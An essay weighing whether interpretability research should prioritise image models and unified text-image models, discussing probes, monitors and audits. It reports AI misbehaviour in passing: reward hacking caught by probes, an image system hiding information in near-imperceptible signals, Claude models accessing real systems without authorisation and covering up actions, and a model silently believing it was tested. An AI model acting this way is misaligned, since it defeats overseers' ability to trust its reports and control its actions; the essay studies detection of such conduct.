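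Prisma worked on models that recognise images. Joseph took a model trained only to give each picture a single label and applied its final classification step separately to each patch of a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet. This labelled the patches on the cat as cat and those on the toilet as toilet. In another experiment, altering the output of one attention head changed the model's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. Sparse autoencoders needed only fairly small changes to work on diffusion models, although Joseph had expected a larger conceptual leap because those models generate in many steps.

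One commenter was happy for some researchers to study other kinds of model but objected to the word "crucial", since mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful in any field, including language. The commenter compared Joseph's argument to saying that researchers can't only study building fusion plants in the United States, because many countries will eventually need them. Nobody has a working plant, so the urgent problem is to get one working anywhere. The commenter thought it sensible to check that images pose no extra obstacle, but saw no reason to expect a method that solves the problem for language to fail on vision. Joseph mostly agreed and said the comment might change how she presented the project.

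Another commenter argued that image models are worth studying whatever AGI looks like, because some discoveries may hold for all networks but be easier to make in image models. An image model is much smaller than a language model that does something comparably impressive. Researchers also sometimes know exactly what an image model's output should be. An image autoencoder, for instance, should return the picture it received. Nobody knows what probability a perfect language model would give to every possible next word, so researchers can judge only roughly whether a part of a language model is doing the right thing.

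The same commenter suspected that language misleads researchers by seeming easy to understand. They tend to pick a concept that already has a name and look for it in the network, but a language model may also rely on many useful categories that nobody has named, which the commenter called "frobnoloids". Image generators should be full of them, since they handle light, texture and composition in ways that viewers recognise but can't put into words. Researchers who learned to work with unnamed concepts in image generators might then find them in language models too.

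Joseph went further, arguing that language is an unusually easy case because it has already divided the world into units that suit people. Bees see ultraviolet light, turtles navigate by magnetic fields, and a future AI might take in kinds of data for which people have no vocabulary. Methods developed outside language could therefore be the general ones, with language as a special case. She called these ideas intuitions she had yet to formalise.

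### How the arguments have aged

Interpretability has since become more useful, at least for language models. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Three leading open models did this in 50 to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers averaged differences between simple code examples to find a direction in the hidden states that accompanies the behaviour, much as Zeng and colleagues built their steering vectors. The probes caught cases that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning missed.

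This weakens the fusion comparison but adds little to the case for image research. Once one fusion plant produces some power, there is more reason to build others abroad, but also more reason to improve the first. The commenter had also objected only to mechanistic interpretability, and granted that interpretability in a broader sense was often useful. A probe detects a signal without explaining how the network computes it, so Goodfire's result does little to answer that objection.

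Small model size is now a somewhat weaker reason to prioritize image interpretability. Stable Diffusion was much smaller than the language models of its day, but a model that writes and draws with one transformer has no separate, smaller image network to study. Knowing the correct output also helps researchers study an autoencoder, which should reproduce the picture it is given, but not a generator, which can draw "a dog" in countless correct ways.

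The argument about nameless concepts has more support. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay reinterpreting a well-known neuron in an image classifier. The neuron responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which had looked like evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata noticed that it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. It seems to detect a pointed shape, which researchers had been describing as a list of objects.

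Cammarata applied the lesson to language models, where it helps to ask how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The new estimate is that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. This is close to what the commenter had hoped for, which was that an image model would make a mistake about concepts obvious and that the mistake would also matter for text.

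It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the lesson, because Cammarata also had much better AI tools for describing neurons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but warns against comparing the old and new percentages directly. Neel Nanda, who had collaborated on Joseph's post, worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world if it fires together with one for socks. The original neuron also came from a classifier, so the episode supports studying vision models in general more than studying image generators.

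### When the drawing weights belong to the agent

A more recent reason to prioritize image interpretability is that training a unified model on pictures can change the weights it uses to produce text. BAGEL refuses far less often than the language model it started from, and Muse Image learned to check its work through training that rewarded better pictures. In a model that uses the same weights for text and images, such rewards could also affect how it plans, or how honestly it reports what it has done.

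Image generators can also game their training. To check what its reward-hacking signal meant, Goodfire looked for internet passages that activated it strongly. One described a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. It cheated by using a nearly imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later. Although the system was hardly an agent with long-term plans, it found a shortcut its developers didn't want, which is also how reward hacking starts in language models.

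The best objection to giving image interpretability more priority is that interpretability tools built for text already work on the shared weights. A probe can read a shared transformer's hidden states while the model plans, writes and calls tools. If training on images had made the model more deceptive, the probe would have a good chance of detecting this even if nobody understood how the model generates images.

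Harmful actions also happen mostly through text. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the failures that the company's standard tests check for in its GPT-6.2 models: bypassing restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, destroying or exposing data, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Agents would do nearly all of this by writing messages, code or commands, and none of it requires an image. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses Claude models' unauthorised access to real computer systems, which did not require images either.

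This objection is mostly right for current agents, but it has two gaps. First, a probe trained on text may fail at image positions, since even a shared transformer can keep its text and image states far apart. Steering vectors carry over from text to images in some of these models, but a direction that works for steering may still be a poor detector. Second, the objection doesn't account for robots. A text-only monitor would cover the instruction given to mimic-video but nothing after it.

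UniAR would make a good test because its final training rewarded pictures that satisfied an object detector. A researcher could build a reward-hacking direction from UniAR's text, as Goodfire did for other models, and see whether it activates when UniAR draws a picture that satisfies the detector but not a person. If it does, developers can supervise picture training with tools they already have. If it clearly doesn't, that would be a much better argument for image interpretability than the shared weights are.

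### Borrowing methods from image research

Image research might also deserve more effort because its methods carry over to language models. The clearest example for diffusion is the steering schedule of Zhou and colleagues, which grew out of a finding about image generators. This reason doesn't depend on shared weights or agents, so it would apply to Stable Diffusion as much as to a unified model.

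Most interpretability methods have moved from language models to image models, so someone who wants a better tool for language models will usually do better to work on language models directly, as DLM-Scope did. Working on image models can also mean solving problems that don't arise with text, such as the lopsided hidden states of FLUX.1.

Studying images first makes sense when the experiment is easier to do with them. Diffusion models, for example, settle a picture's layout before its details, and a person can watch this happen. That should make it easier to check a method for tracking features over time on images before trying it on a half-written paragraph. Such an experiment needs only a small image model and a few people, so it supports keeping some image research going rather than shifting the whole field towards images.

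### Pictures of what a model doesn't write

Unified models make it possible to see some of what a language model computes but doesn't write, as when the V-Lens showed an elephant that the model hadn't mentioned. A standalone image generator can't do this for another model without some translation between their hidden states, so this reason for giving image interpretability more priority applies specifically to unified models.

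Language models already have a strong competitor to it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that turns hidden states into sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The other, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state:

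h → V(h), a description in words → R(V(h)) ≈ h

Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for rebuilding a state close to the original. Leaving important information out of the description should make this harder, so V has to learn to put that information into words. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

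A suspicion like this, a plan or a negation is far easier to express in a sentence than in a picture. The Anthropic tool also works on language models that can't generate images, which include most of the agents that people worry about.

But training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward V for being faithful or even understandable, so a readable description could contain details that the hidden state lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for this reason. In a model that can draw, the V-Lens could provide another check, and it would probably make different mistakes. It has a similar weakness, though, because an image generator will draw a complete scene however little information it receives.

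Images seem most useful when something is hard to describe in words, such as where a robot is about to grip an object, which subgoal images can show. Text is clearly better for finding out whether a chatbot intends to mislead its user.

### Five kinds of system

How much these reasons matter depends on how a system connects its writing, drawing and acting. The table applies them to five kinds of system, assuming the aim is to understand an agent's behaviour.

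| System | Examples | Can interpreting the image generation wait? | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone image generator | Stable Diffusion, FLUX.2-klein | Yes, apart from misuse and bias | Another system, unless this one controls a robot |
| Agent that calls an image generator | MOSS-Image | Yes | The language model and its requests |
| Unified model with fully shared weights | Liquid, HunyuanImage 3.0 | Mostly, if text tools also work on image tokens | Whether they do |
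| Unified model with partly shared or linked weights | Show-o2, BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 | Depends on what the image part can influence | The routes from the image part to text and actions |
| Diffusion language model | DiffusionGemma, Mercury 2.5 | It doesn't generate images | The language model, pass by pass |

A standalone generator can move out of the first row without any change to its weights, as the frozen FLUX 3 network did when mimic attached an action decoder to it. So it's a mistake to fix a network's priority permanently based on what its developer first sold it for.

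When an agent calls a generator, it usually writes the request in words that anyone can read. If the generator produces a misleading chart, an investigator can check whether the request was misleading or the generator drew the chart badly. But it is hard to tell which products work this way. With ChatGPT Images and Muse Image, outsiders can't tell whether research on the image model would concern a tool or the agent itself.

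Counting shared weights isn't enough, as the models with linked weights show. A researcher explaining a text answer from SenseNova-U1 can ignore the generation stream, which affects later text only through finished pictures. Explaining what BAGEL writes after it draws may require studying both copies, because its drawing copy can influence that text directly. In the robot model MachEmbodied-U0, the part that predicts images also produces the movements, so researchers should study that part first.

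A diffusion language model can act as an agent without generating images, and the original argument gives no reason to neglect it. Tools from image research may help researchers study its repeated passes, but they would still be studying a language model. Because DiffusionGemma and LLaDA are openly available, it is hard to justify studying an image generator as a stand-in for them.

### What else researchers could be doing

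The largest interpretability teams have become less willing to fund research that would take a long time to become useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has put more effort into research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

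Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what goes wrong. Claude and other AIs have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic's team has been investigating such incidents, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

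These reasons support looking inside models, but not a general programme on how models draw. They also make the V-Lens more interesting, because written reasoning is unreliable. The incidents involved agents using computers, and the team already has a tool that describes hidden states in words. An investigator would need to expect a lot from the image work to justify leaving one of those incidents to study the internals of an image generator.

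Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well. The paper's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had unexpectedly shown no misalignment in existing tests, and Lindsey's team helped check it by steering it to suppress its awareness of being tested. This is a demanding standard for image research, because few image projects would clearly have improved a decision about whether to release a model.

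The new priorities also conflict with part of the 2024 case for images. The commenter who favoured image models hoped that almost fully understanding one would teach researchers how to interpret networks in general. Both teams have moved away from such long projects. Cammarata partly disagrees with them, and suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. If so, a small image model would be a reasonable place to practise, though so would a small language model.

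Other researchers don't have to share Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's priorities. The DeepMind team advises choosing problems by comparative advantage. A university group has little chance of examining Claude's hidden states after an incident, but it can download and experiment on BAGEL or Show-o2. Amodei recommends interpretability to academics partly because much of it doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. Unified models are also new enough that a small project can still answer a basic question about them, such as whether a deception probe trained on text also works while the model generates an image.

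Only the companies can examine the hidden states of their own agents before and after training on pictures, and doing so is inexpensive. If such training changed what the existing text monitors detect, the developer would have a reason to find out how, and the investigation might well extend to the parts of the model that handle images.
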